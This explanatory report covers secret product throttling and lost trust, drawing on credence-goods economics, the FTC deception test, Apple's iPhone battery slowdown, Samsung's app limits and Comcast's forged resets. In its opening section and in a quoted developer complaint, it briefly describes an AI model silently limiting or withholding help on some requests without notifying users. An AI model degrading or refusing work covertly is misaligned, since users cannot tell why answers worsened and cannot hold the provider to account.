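# What happened to trust after companies were caught secretly throttling product performance

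## What secret throttling is and how loss of trust is measured

Throttling means deliberately limiting how fast or how well a product works. Companies do it for many reasons, some of them good, and it becomes contentious mainly when buyers learn of it from someone else. The three standard cases are Apple, which slowed down iPhones with ageing batteries; the American internet provider Comcast, which interfered with its subscribers' file-sharing; and Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software ran the emission controls properly only during official tests. The issue came up again in 2025 and 2026, when users of AI services experienced unannounced drops in quality and the AI company Anthropic introduced a limit, invisible to users, on some AI research requests.

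Undisclosed degradation is any reduction in performance that a company does not tell the affected people about. The term is broader than throttling because it includes accidental reductions, such as those caused by a faulty update, as well as deliberate ones. Customers usually cannot tell whether a reduction was deliberate, and for a while the company's own support staff may not be able to either.

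An invented product makes the distinctions easier to follow. A cordless vacuum cleaner comes in a box that promises 40 minutes at full suction. After the 200th charge its software lowers the suction by a fifth, and no light or message marks the change. The manufacturer knows that worn batteries sometimes cut out under full load. It also knows that machines running at lower power come back less often under warranty. Four questions help to sort a case like this one:

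- Was the reduction deliberate?
- Whom did it benefit?
- Was there a sound technical reason for it?
- Did the product behave differently under test?

The reduction in the vacuum cleaner's suction is clearly deliberate. It spares the owner sudden shut-offs, and the manufacturer pays for fewer repairs. The technical reason is valid but only partly justifies the limit, which starts after a fixed number of charges and so also weakens machines whose batteries are still healthy. A good reason for lowering the suction also doesn't by itself justify keeping it secret, though companies defending themselves tend to argue as if it did.

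Product tests can miss throttling. A magazine that reviews a new vacuum cleaner will never reach the 200th charge, so its rating describes a machine that long-standing owners no longer have. A reviewer could fix this by borrowing an old unit. Software that recognises a test and performs better during it is a much worse problem, because repeating the same test will never expose it.

### Why buyers depend on being told

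Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because a buyer has to drink it to judge it. Phillip Nelson proposed these two categories in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot readily judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the part on the bill.

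Later writers have used the term "credence goods" in two ways, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Some mean cases where buyers, like the car owner, do not know what they need but can tell whether the purchase helped. Others mean cases where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, like someone paying extra for tuna from dolphin-friendly boats or for electricity from a low-emission plant. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a paper on competition in such markets, calls products with hidden attributes of this second kind "label credence goods".

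Hidden throttling mostly falls in the same category as the tuna. A driver cannot sense the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust. The vacuum cleaner is a mixed case, since its owner may notice that it picks up less than it did but cannot see whether the cause is a clogged filter, a dying battery or the software. The owner therefore doesn't know whether to clean the filter, replace the battery or complain.

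*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a research review, distinguishes several ways in which a better-informed seller can cheat. Two fit throttling. Underprovision means supplying less than the customer needs, as when a mechanic replaces only the gasket of a broken cooler and it soon leaks again. Overcharging means billing for a better service than the one supplied, as when the mechanic replaces the gasket but charges for a new cooler. Model substitution, in which an AI company serves a different or cheaper version of a model than the one it advertises, would be overcharging in this sense.

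Competition may not prevent this kind of deception. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model two repair shops that charge the same hourly price and customers who must spend time or money to get a second opinion. They prove that every equilibrium of this market involves fraud. The fraud in their model is unnecessary work, which is nearly the opposite of throttling. But their customers can refuse to pay if the repair fails, whereas the owner of a secretly throttled product does not know there is anything to object to.

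There is experimental evidence too. Dulleck and colleagues put 936 people into laboratory markets where sellers knew which of two qualities a buyer needed and buyers did not. A buyer who received too low a quality got nothing of value from it. The experimenters switched four conditions on and off in every combination, making sixteen markets in all:

- liability, a rule that the seller must supply sufficient quality;
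- verifiability, a rule that the seller must charge for the quality actually supplied;
- reputation, which let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, which let buyers choose among several sellers.

In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, liability made a crucial difference to market efficiency, while reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently supplied too little. An earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, found that reputation does improve outcomes for experience goods, where buyers can see afterwards what they received. Together, the two results suggest that reputation improves sellers' behavior only to the extent that customers can tell when they have been let down.

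Verifiability had at best a minor effect in the experiment, which suggests that disclosure alone may not solve the problem. The result may not apply directly to throttled products, however. Buyers in the laboratory did not know which quality they needed, so learning which one they had received was of limited use, whereas the owner of a vacuum cleaner knows that strong suction is better than weak. Each buyer in the experiment also knew only how a seller had treated them in the past, not how other buyers had fared, while a newspaper story about a throttled product reaches many buyers at once.

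More recent work on AI has found somewhat more benefit from disclosure. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, reports that in experiments by Erlei, bringing generative AI into dealings between human sellers and human buyers improved the market under transparency rules, but the gains disappeared under obfuscation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that in simulations where AI models played both buyers and sellers, every buyer was willing to trade once sellers were liable for solving the buyer's problem, although most types of seller still overcharged them. Simulated buyers are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is a reason to doubt a company that cites its customer numbers as proof of trust, because people will keep buying from a seller they expect to cheat them if the deal still leaves them better off than no deal.

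### General disclosure and notice at the time

General disclosure is a statement in a policy, contract or technical report that a product may be limited in some circumstances. An example would be the sentence "The appliance may adjust its performance to protect components" on page 61 of the vacuum cleaner's manual. Notice at the time is a message telling users that a limit applies to them now, such as a light on the handle that comes on when the software lowers the suction.

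A customer who reads on page 61 that a vacuum cleaner has a limit still cannot tell whether it explains today's weak suction. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Jonathon Ready (2026) made this complaint about a limit that Anthropic had disclosed in its model's technical report. He wrote that a developer who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the model is confused, the problem is unsolvable, or a hidden restriction is responsible. Disclosing a limit in general terms can even spread the doubt, because people it never affects now have a reason to suspect it.

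Companies have arguments for stopping there. A notice shows exactly where a limit begins, which can help the people the company wants to stop get around it. Frequent notices also become less effective. Neither argument helps the maker of the vacuum cleaner much, since its customers are not trying to get around the limit and would see the light come on only once.

### The American test for deception

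Sellers have no general duty to reveal everything a buyer would like to know. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, explained how it recognises deception in a letter to Congress in October 1983. The FTC's policy statement (1983) has three parts:

1. There is a statement, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
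2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

The letter sums up earlier cases and is not a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it. Even so, the FTC (2016) restated the same test in a later policy statement.

The promise of 40 minutes at full suction stops being true after the vacuum cleaner's 200th charge. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a seller can commit a deceptive omission by leaving out a fact that would have corrected a reasonable belief created by its other claims. The FTC only has to show that the claim is likely to mislead people, not that it actually misled a customer.

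The manufacturer's best defense is that everybody knows batteries fade, and a reasonable buyer probably expects a shorter running time after a couple of years. It is much harder to argue that a buyer expects software to weaken the suction on a fixed schedule, regardless of the battery's condition. The FTC doesn't need to show that most buyers were misled, because it treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

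The disclosure on page 61 would probably not protect the company. According to the statement, fine print and pro forma disclaimers may fail to correct a misleading impression. It cites a case against the retailer Giant Food in which the examiner found that very few readers would read the small type. In a case against Litton Industries, however, the FTC accepted fine print for a qualification of "only limited relevance". Fine print therefore protects a company less when the hidden fact matters more to the buyer.

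Materiality is the easiest part to satisfy here. The FTC regards information about performance, durability or quality as likely to be material, and it considers decisions other than whether to buy. For example, an owner who believes the machine has worn out may replace it when a new battery would have been enough. If the software lowered the suction by one per cent and no buyer would have chosen differently, the omission would not be material and the case would fail.

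None of the three parts requires an intention to deceive, so proving that a reduction was accidental does not clear the company. The seller's knowledge still matters, because the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information to evaluate the product.

Two other passages connect the test with credence goods. The FTC said it would hesitate to bring a deception case over goods that are inexpensive, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat custom and have little to gain from lying. Products that can be secretly throttled are, at the least, not easy to evaluate. The statement also notes that an omission that isn't deceptive may still be unfair, as with home insulation. Buyers had no standard way to measure how well insulation worked, so the FTC prescribed a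 test method and required sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. This requirement goes much further than a ban on misleading customers about qualities they cannot measure.

### Measuring the loss of trust

Trust here means a buyer's willingness to rely on a company's word about things the buyer cannot check. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use five kinds of evidence, each of which is also affected by factors other than trust.

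| Measure | What it captures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Opinions, including those of people who neither complain nor leave | Question wording, recent headlines |
| Sales | Choices that cost buyers money | Prices, new models, discounts after a scandal |
| Resale prices | What second-hand buyers will pay for the affected product | Repairs that change how it works, owners rushing to sell, company buybacks |
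| Complaints | Problems that customers noticed and blamed on the company | Press coverage, ease of filing, hope of compensation |
| Cancellations | Decisions to end a running service | Contracts, the effort of moving, a lack of alternatives |

A fall in any of these figures means little without a comparison. If the resale price of the vacuum cleaner drops by 10 per cent in the six months after the story breaks, while prices for rival machines drop by 6 per cent, the difference of four percentage points is a first estimate of the damage. This assumes that the scandal did not affect the rivals' prices. The estimate is too low if buyers concluded that every manufacturer throttles its products and rivals' prices fell partly for that reason, and too high if buyers switched to the rivals and held their prices up. Even a sound estimate includes more than distrust, because a machine that loses a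 fifth of its suction is worth less even to somebody who trusts the manufacturer completely.

Complaint counts are a weak measure of lost trust when the harm is hidden. Before anyone discovers the throttling software, owners blame the filter or the battery, and the manufacturer receives few complaints. Afterwards, many people whose machines are working normally may complain. The count tracks publicity at least as closely as it tracks harm, and a low count is not evidence that customers would be content if they knew about the throttling.

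Staying with a company is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because customers may distrust it but be unable to leave easily. Telecompetitor's *ACSI ISPs Rate Poorly on Customer Satisfaction* reports one set of results from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a survey that scores industries out of 100. Internet providers averaged 65, the lowest of 44 industries, while wireless service averaged 72. ACSI attributed the low score to weak competition, which made it hard for unhappy subscribers to find another supplier. A low cancellation rate in such a market is almost no evidence of trust. *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs*, by Nagengast, Evanschitzky and colleagues, notes that favourable attitudes in retailing do not necessarily lead to repeat purchases either.

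Dissatisfied customers can stay with a company for years. Ham (2026), in *Pent-Up Defection Is Building. Innovation Offers a Way Out*, describes complaints rising across the American economy while customer retention stays high. The title suggests that some of these customers may be waiting for somewhere to go, which is plausible, although Ham is a director at ACSI and has a professional interest in the importance of satisfaction scores. Dissatisfaction can cost a company money even when its customers cannot leave. Morgeson (2026), in *Does Customer Satisfaction Matter in Monopolies Like Energy Utilities*, reports a study of American public utilities by Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego, which found that higher satisfaction raised a utility's future profits.

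When customers can leave, their departures distort later surveys. IP Carrier (2013), a telecommunications blog, described how satisfaction with fixed-line telephone companies rose while the business shrank. Unhappy customers were leaving, and those who remained had been happier all along. A company that loses its angriest users after a scandal can show the same improvement without regaining anyone's trust. Researchers therefore need to report how many customers left alongside any survey of current ones or, better, survey the same people before and after the scandal.

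## Apple's battery slowdown and Samsung's app limits

In January 2017 Apple released a software update that slowed down some iPhones with worn batteries, but it did not disclose this for almost eleven months. The update addressed a fault that made phones switch off without warning. Five years later Samsung sold a flagship phone whose software slowed the processor in many apps to prevent overheating. Both companies limited performance for technical reasons, and both were taken to court mainly for not disclosing it.

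### Why a worn battery can shut a phone down

A battery can hold plenty of energy and still be unable to deliver it fast enough. Every lithium-ion battery has some internal resistance, and the more current a phone draws, the more voltage the battery loses inside itself. The voltage that reaches the phone is

V = E − I × R

where E is the battery's voltage at rest, I is the current and R is the internal resistance. Chemical ageing raises R, and so does cold. A low charge reduces E. The phone's chips need a minimum voltage to work reliably, so the phone switches itself off when V falls below it.

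A processor running at full speed needs a certain amount of power, which is voltage multiplied by current. If the voltage drops, the phone has to draw more current to get the same power, which makes the voltage drop further. The table shows this effect with invented but plausible numbers, for a battery that rests at 3.6 volts in a phone that switches off below 3.0 volts.

| Battery | Resistance | Power needed | Current drawn | Voltage reaching the phone |
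|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.10 ohms | 9 watts | 2.7 amps | 3.3 volts |
| Worn | 0.25 ohms | 9 watts | 3.2 amps | 2.8 volts: the phone shuts down |
| Worn, with a cap on power | 0.25 ohms | 6 watts | 1.9 amps | 3.1 volts |

In *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a set of slides for a Canadian parliamentary committee, Poole (2018) described iPhone 6s models shutting down with 30 per cent of their charge left.

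The fullest public account of what Apple did comes from a British lawsuit, *Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026). According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's March 2026 judgment, Apple received reports of sudden shutdowns in about autumn 2016, mostly from owners of the iPhone 6s and 6s Plus. A small number of those phones had defective batteries. In the others, ageing batteries struggled to meet the higher power demands of newer apps such as Snapchat.

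Apple responded with a "performance management feature" in iOS 10.2.1, released on 23 January 2017. The feature took account of the temperature, the remaining charge and the battery's chemical age. If a shutdown seemed likely, it limited how much power parts of the phone could use, for instance by capping the top speed of the main and graphics processors or by dimming the screen. A slower processor needs less power at any moment, as the last row of the table shows, but takes longer over the same task. Apple maintains that most users would never notice, but accepts that some would see a dimmer screen, hear a quieter speaker or wait longer for apps to open.

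Apple mentioned none of this in the notes that came with the update, which said that it "includes bug fixes and improves the security of your iPhone or iPad". In February Apple added that the update "improves power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns on iPhone", but still did not mention that this could slow the phone.

### How owners found the limit

Primate Labs, founded by John Poole, makes Geekbench, an app that scores how fast a phone or computer runs. According to Poole's slides, Geekbench users began complaining of slow iPhones in September 2017. Primate Labs could not find a cause or reproduce the problem, as one would expect if its test phones had healthy batteries.

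In December, a Reddit user called TeckFire posted evidence that the slowdown was linked to the battery. TeckFire ran the Geekbench speed test on an iPhone 6s that had become slow, replaced the battery and ran the test again. The single-core score rose 72 per cent, from 1,466 to 2,526. A new battery should make a phone last longer between charges, but there was no obvious reason for it to make the processor faster unless the phone was adjusting the processor to suit the battery.

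One phone could have had an unusual fault, so Poole examined about 120,000 scores that Geekbench users had uploaded for the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7. In a post on the company's website, Geekbench (2017) plotted how common each score was under different versions of Apple's operating system. Poole left out results from phones in low-power mode because that battery-saving setting, which owners switch on themselves, would also have lowered scores.

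Under iOS 10.2.0, the iPhone 6s scores formed a single hump around the average. Under 10.2.1, most phones still scored near the average, but four smaller humps had appeared at lower scores, and the pattern was more pronounced under 11.2.0. The iPhone 7 scores looked the same under 10.2.0, 10.2.1 and 11.1.2, then began to split in the same way under 11.2.0.

Poole argued mainly from timing. Batteries wear out gradually, and the change between two consecutive versions of the software was too abrupt for wear alone to explain. The separate humps also suggest a software cause. Phones have batteries in every state of wear, so if wear slowed them directly, their scores should trail off smoothly. A program that moved each phone down to one of a few fixed speeds would instead produce distinct clusters.

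People are more likely to test a phone that already feels slow, so Poole's plots are a poor guide to how many iPhones Apple had slowed. They are much better evidence that a limit existed, because extra tests from worried owners would make the humps taller but wouldn't create them at the same few scores. Poole later compared 1,580 American results with 192 Canadian ones and found a similar pattern, though the Canadian sample was small.

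Poole also explained that the missing notice mattered because users expect a phone either to run at full speed or to tell them it is in low-power mode, and Apple had created a third state they did not know about. Poole predicted that owners would conclude they needed a new phone when they only needed a new battery, and that the episode would feed the suspicion that companies design products to wear out early.

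### What Apple said and changed

Apple confirmed the practice within days of Poole's post. In its first statement, reproduced in Full City Press' *iPhone Batteries and Performance* (2017), Apple explained that old, cold or nearly empty batteries cannot always supply peak current. It described the feature as a way "to smooth out the instantaneous peaks only when needed" and disclosed that it had extended the feature to the iPhone 7. Apple did not apologize in the statement, and its wording made slowing the phones sound like an improvement.

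Apple apologized on 28 December, after several owners had sued. Business Insider's *Apple apologizes for slowing down iPhones with older batteries* reprints the letter, in which Apple wrote, "We know that some of you feel Apple has let you down." The company also denied ever degrading a product to make customers upgrade. That addressed the worst suspicion, but owners also complained that they might have upgraded needlessly, whatever Apple intended.

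Apple also offered practical remedies. It cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29 until the end of 2018, according to its letter as quoted in *Apple’s Message to Customers About iPhone Batteries and Performance*. Millions of owners accepted the offer. Apple also promised a software update that would show owners the condition of their battery.

That update, iOS 11.3, arrived in March 2018 with a battery-health screen and a redesigned limit. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the limit was now off by default and came on only after a phone had actually shut down. The phone then displayed a notice that the limit was on, with an option to turn it off. In just over fourteen months, Apple had gone from saying almost nothing about the limit to notifying owners when it came on, while keeping the feature.

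### Fines and settlements

Regulators and owners in several countries pursued Apple over the same conduct, mostly under consumer protection law.

| When | Who acted | What Apple paid or promised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Italy's competition authority | €10 million in fines |
| May 2019 | The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | No fine, but formal undertakings to give clearer information |
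| February 2020 | France's consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF | €25 million, and a notice on Apple's French website for a month |
| Early 2020 | American iPhone owners, in a class action | Between $310 million and $500 million |
| November 2020 | 33 American states and the District of Columbia | $113 million, and a duty to inform users |

The French case is the clearest example of a deceptive omission. The DGCCRF objected that Apple had not told owners that the updates could slow their phones. The Italian authority went further, criticising Apple for pressing owners to install an update that could lead them to replace their phones sooner. Half of Apple's Italian fine was for failing to tell buyers enough about how long batteries last and how to look after or replace them. On the same day, the authority fined Samsung €5 million for pressing Galaxy Note 4 owners to install software designed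 for a newer model.

The American class settlement covered several models from the iPhone 6 to the iPhone 7 Plus. It offered $25 for each eligible phone, adjusted up or down with the number of claims. Apple had agreed to pay at least $310 million and at most $500 million, the widely quoted figure. Only a small share of owners claimed, so Apple paid far less than the maximum, but the guaranteed minimum meant that claimants received about $92 each in January 2024.

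News reports of the $113 million settlement disagree about whether 33 or 34 states took part, because the higher figure counts the District of Columbia. The more lasting part of the deal required Apple to give truthful information about battery health and power management on its website, in update notes and on the phone itself. In its British undertakings, Apple also agreed to notify users clearly if a future update materially changed how performance management affected their phones, but neither agreement stopped Apple from limiting performance.

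Even if Apple had paid the full $500 million to American owners and the $113 million to the states, the total would have been less than one day of its 2020 revenue.

Apple acknowledged that it had slowed phones and apologised for how it had communicated, but it denied wrongdoing in both American settlements. Its undertakings to the CMA did not involve a court ruling that it had broken the law either. Apple's case therefore produced several large payments but little judicial analysis of whether failing to tell customers about the slowdown was unlawful.

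### The British claim

A UK claim may supply some of that analysis. Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, brought it in June 2022 on behalf of British owners, who are included unless they opt out. After the tribunal let the case proceed, Insurance Journal's *Mass London Lawsuit Against Apple Over iPhone Batteries Can Proceed, Tribunal Rules* (2023) put the damages sought at up to £1.6 billion, with a midpoint of £853 million. Apple called the lawsuit baseless. The claim has since narrowed, so those figures may no longer reflect what is at stake.

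Gutmann is suing under competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. He argues that concealing the slowdown let Apple avoid compensating owners or cutting prices, and discouraged people from switching to rivals such as Samsung. This is harder to prove than deception alone, because he must show that Apple was dominant and that its silence harmed competition or exploited customers.

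Gutmann has also narrowed his case, which is now mostly about secrecy. He accepts that the phones and their batteries were not defective, that introducing the limit was not in itself an abuse, and that Apple did not slow phones in order to sell new ones. He dropped an allegation that the slowed phones fell below a legal standard, although he still says they were materially worse to use.

Apple asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to dismiss even that claim. It argued that a lack of transparency cannot by itself be an abuse, and cited the tribunal's earlier remark that manufacturers have no general duty to explain their engineering compromises. In March 2026 the judges refused to dismiss the whole claim. They distinguished designing a phone from altering one that a customer already owns without explaining the drawback or letting the customer decline. They decided that the argument deserved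 a trial, but did not decide whether Apple had abused its position.

Apple won two points. A May 2026 order by the Competition Appeal Tribunal removed from the claim everything after 29 March 2018, when iOS 11.3 came out, and all phones that already had the limit installed before their owners began using them. Apple still had to pay £175,000 towards Gutmann's costs.

The parties have since argued over the confidentiality of Apple's documents. Apple marked all of the roughly 240 documents it had disclosed as confidential. According to a Competition Appeal Tribunal ruling, Apple did not actively dispute that some plainly were not confidential, and it agreed to review them. The tribunal also gave three representatives of the firm funding the claim access to the confidential papers, over Apple's objections. In July 2026 the tribunal provisionally scheduled a four-week first trial for the summer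 term of 2028, more than eleven years after the update.

### Samsung's Game Optimizing Service

Samsung's Galaxy S22 series went on sale in early 2022 with a preinstalled app called the Game Optimizing Service (GOS), which slowed the processors during demanding tasks to limit heat. According to SamMobile (2026), it slowed more than 1,000 apps and games, was on by default, and could not be turned off until Samsung released an update that added the option. Samsung said at the time that the service did not manage apps other than games, but users circulated lists that included many everyday apps.

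Phones commonly slow down when they get hot, as reviewers know, but GOS slowed apps based on their identity. Korean users demonstrated this by changing a benchmark app's internal name to that of the game *Genshin Impact*. The renamed app gave the phone exactly the same work, but its score fell by more than half. Under their own names, benchmark apps reportedly ran at full speed.

In March 2022 Geekbench removed the Galaxy S22 and the three previous generations of Galaxy S phones from its Android rankings because Samsung's app limits exempted benchmark apps. It regarded the exemption as benchmark manipulation, since a score is useful only if it indicates how fast the phone will run other software. Apple's limit applied to benchmark apps as well as other software, so an ordinary owner could expose it by running a benchmark.

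GOS slowed down apps on a list, so benchmarks could run at full speed simply because they were not on it. It did not have to recognise an official test, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did, so comparing the two goes a little too far. Samsung may or may not have set out to mislead reviewers, but the result was much the same for someone choosing a phone by its benchmark score.

About 1,880 Korean owners sued Samsung for 300,000 won (about $200) each and lost the first trial in June 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy S22 Consumers Lose First Trial in Class Action* reports that the Seoul Central District Court dismissed every claim and ordered the owners to pay the costs. It did so even though it found "deceptive labeling and advertising that was likely to mislead consumers" (Android Authority, 2025).

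A South Korean trial court rejected iPhone owners' claims against Apple, but in December 2023 an appeal court awarded seven of them 70,000 won each. After Samsung won its case, Asia Business Daily's *'GOS Lawsuit' Users Lose to Samsung* noted that GOS affected certain demanding games, while Apple's update affected the processors of all users. That difference favours Samsung only if buyers of an expensive phone do not much care how it runs such games, and Samsung's own interest in managing those games suggests that buyers do care.

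Samsung's victory did not last either. Financial News' *Second Trial Begins for Collective Lawsuit over Galaxy S22 GOS Performance Degradation* (2025) describes a December 2025 appeal hearing at which the judges proposed that Samsung pay compensation. On 18 March 2026 the Seoul High Court issued a compulsory mediation decision, which became final because neither side objected in time. PhoneArena's *Samsung forced to compensate some Galaxy S22 owners* reports that the amount is undisclosed. A mediation decision is closer to an imposed settlement than to a finding of liability, although some headlines presented this one as a court ordering Samsung to pay for its wrongdoing.

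The owners' claims totaled about 565 million won, a trivial sum for Samsung. In September 2026, SamMobile reported that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission was considering a fine of between 32.18 billion and 64.36 billion won, with a decision due on 14 October. Even the lower figure, about $24 million, is 57 times the owners' combined claims.

### The limit or the silence

Apple argued that sudden shutdowns were worse than slower phones. In its letter of 28 December, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple to Offer $29 iPhone Battery Replacements, More Battery Health Info* (2017), the company called such shutdowns unacceptable and mentioned lost calls and missed pictures. Apple had already told reporters in February 2017 that the update had reduced unexpected shutdowns by more than 80 per cent on the iPhone 6s and more than 70 per cent on the iPhone 6. The Reddit user whose explanation Geekbench quoted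 called the slowdown a bad experience, but still preferred it to a phone that died at 40 per cent.

A new battery would have fixed both the slowdowns and the shutdowns for $79, but owners who did not know the battery was responsible had no reason to buy one. Anyone who replaced the whole phone instead spent several hundred dollars more than necessary. For most owners, a slow phone was probably better than one that shut down, so the limit was a reasonable stopgap until they could change the battery, but Apple's silence made it likely that many never would.

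By not disclosing the slowdown, Apple also hid a symptom from owners. A phone that switches off at 30 per cent charge is obviously faulty, and its owner can ask for a repair, perhaps under warranty, but one that opens apps a little more slowly just seems old. In economists' terms, Apple had turned a fault that customers could experience into one they had to take on trust.

In its defence to the British claim, quoted by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, Apple says it did not disclose the slowdown at first because it had not yet gathered comprehensive data on how the feature performed in the field. It wanted feedback from people who had not been told to expect a slowdown, and it notes that complaints increased once it published the details. The concern is reasonable, because people who hear that their phones may be slow are more likely to notice delays.

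A lack of data is still a weak excuse for not telling hundreds of millions of customers about the slowdown. Apple could have studied a smaller group of volunteers, and it had already released test versions of the update. By February 2017 it had enough data to advertise the fall in shutdowns. That December it extended the limit to the iPhone 7, again without telling owners about the effect on speed. The judges said it was unclear why a lack of data should have prevented Apple from explaining the feature or letting people refuse it. Gutmann does not accept that this was the real reason, and the trial may settle the question.

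After iOS 11.3, iPhones could still slow themselves to avoid a shutdown, but owners received a notice and could switch the limit off. The tribunal found no arguable case of abuse in that arrangement, which is the best evidence that Apple's silence was a greater fault than the slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because Apple also changed the limit itself when it added the notice. The original version could slow a phone that had never shut down, and owners couldn't turn it off. Some owners would sensibly have accepted an occasional shutdown to keep full speed, so they would still have had a legitimate complaint if Apple had added a notice without a switch.

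The tribunal also ruled for Apple on phones sold with the limit already installed, but this gives other manufacturers limited reassurance. The ruling concerned abuse of a dominant position, and Gutmann had already accepted that those phones met the relevant standards. Samsung's limit was also present at purchase, and the Korean court still found the advertising misleading.

In Samsung's case more of the fault lay in the limit itself. Apple's feature responded to the state of the battery, whereas the renamed benchmark shows that GOS could slow one app and spare another that made identical demands on the phone. A message on the screen when a game started would have helped people who already owned a Galaxy S22, but not people still comparing phones, because the published scores would still have reflected a speed that many of their games could not reach.

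## Internet providers' hidden interference with traffic

Just as Samsung's software slowed particular apps, the cable company Comcast interfered with particular kinds of internet traffic. By early 2007 Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, was cutting off many of its subscribers' uploads on BitTorrent and other file-sharing networks, and it denied doing so for months. Traffic shaping, which means slowing, delaying or blocking some kinds of data, was already common among providers. Comcast's method stood out because it made each of the two connected computers appear to the other to have ended the connection.

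### How Comcast cut off uploads

BitTorrent lets people share large files without a central server. Each computer downloads pieces of a file from others that have them and uploads pieces to computers that need them, so downloads depend on other people's uploads. Peer-to-peer networks like this were notorious for piracy, but broadcasters, game companies and open-source programmers also used them.

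Computers on these networks usually communicate through TCP, a standard set of rules for exchanging data reliably. If one computer detects a serious error, it sends a "reset" packet, and the other closes the connection. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, later described how Comcast used this rule in its order *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008). Comcast's equipment, made by the Canadian company Sandvine, inspected subscribers' traffic and counted the peer-to-peer uploads in an area. When there were too many, it ended some of them by sending forged reset packets.

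Suppose that Ana, a Comcast subscriber, is offering a file, and Ben, who uses another provider, wants it.

1. Ben's computer connects to Ana's and asks for the file.
2. The Sandvine equipment recognises a BitTorrent upload and picks it for interruption.
3. The equipment sends Ben's computer a reset packet that carries Ana's address, and sends Ana's computer one that carries Ben's.
4. Both computers close the connection. Ben sees that Ana has hung up, and Ana sees that Ben has.

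*Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic* (Svensson, 2007), the Associated Press story that made Comcast's interference widely known, compared it to a telephone operator who breaks into a call and says goodbye to each person in the other's voice. The two users whose connection was cut had no reason to suspect Comcast. One might conclude that her software was faulty, and the other that the file was no longer available.

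### How a subscriber found it

Robb Topolski, a software tester in Oregon, was trying to share rare early recordings from wax cylinders. In late winter 2007, he noticed that people were queuing for his files on one network, eDonkey, but nobody was queuing on another, Gnutella. Topolski told the FCC in *Comments of Robert M. Topolski* (2008) that some of the people queuing on eDonkey were running a program that should have preferred his shorter Gnutella queue.

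Topolski recorded his traffic with a packet sniffer, a program that logs what a computer sends and receives, and found reset packets that should not have been there. He posted his findings on an internet forum on 12 May 2007. All of his Gnutella uploads failed, as did about 75 per cent of those on eDonkey, and resets ended about 40 per cent of his BitTorrent upload connections. Topolski was out of work because of illness, which slowed his testing but let him repeat it at all hours, and the failure rates barely changed.

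A reset logged at one end of a connection might really have come from the other computer, so the AP recorded both ends. Its reporters chose the King James Bible as a test file because it is out of copyright and a convenient size, and tried to transfer it from Comcast connections near Philadelphia and San Francisco. AP's *Comcast Blocks Bible From Being Uploaded* reports that two of three attempts failed and the third began only after ten minutes. In the San Francisco test, both computers received resets that neither had sent. The AP found no interference on three connections from other providers, but it also found none on a Comcast connection in Boston, which it could test only with a more popular file.

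The AP also looked at the resets reaching a computer on Time Warner Cable's network as it downloaded from a large group of BitTorrent users. More than half of the resets carried the addresses of Comcast subscribers, who made up only about a fifth of American broadband customers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, ran more than a dozen tests of its own. In November, Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007) described sharing a public-domain book from Comcast connections in California and Oregon, again with logs at both ends. Each computer typically received three to five resets that the other had no record of sending. The EFF repeated the test through several other providers to rule out interference elsewhere on the route, and only connections into Comcast's network failed.

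Comcast's equipment apparently also disrupted programs that had nothing to do with file-sharing. Eckersley and colleagues considered it credible that users had reported problems with Lotus Notes, a business program for email and calendars. The problems stopped after public discussion, presumably because Comcast had adjusted its system. If so, Comcast had accidentally disrupted Lotus Notes while deliberately limiting file-sharing, and the affected offices had even less reason than Topolski to suspect their internet provider.

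### Comcast's changing account

Comcast changed its explanation several times as evidence accumulated. The table draws on the FCC's order and on the *Comcast Timeline*, which Free Press, one of the groups that complained to the FCC, compiled from press reports.

| Date | Comcast's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | "We're not blocking access to any application, and we don't throttle any traffic" | Topolski had published his packet logs in May |
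| September 2007 | It used no technique designed to disrupt BitTorrent | The EFF's test uploads failed |
| October 2007 | It sometimes delayed peer-to-peer traffic during heavy congestion, but forged no packets | Logs at both ends recorded resets that neither computer had sent |
| Early 2008 | It sent resets only at times of heavy traffic | Topolski's uploads failed at the same rate at every hour |
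| July 2008 | Its system worked regardless of overall congestion or time of day, and interrupted about 10 per cent of peer-to-peer uploads | Independent tests suggested a higher share |

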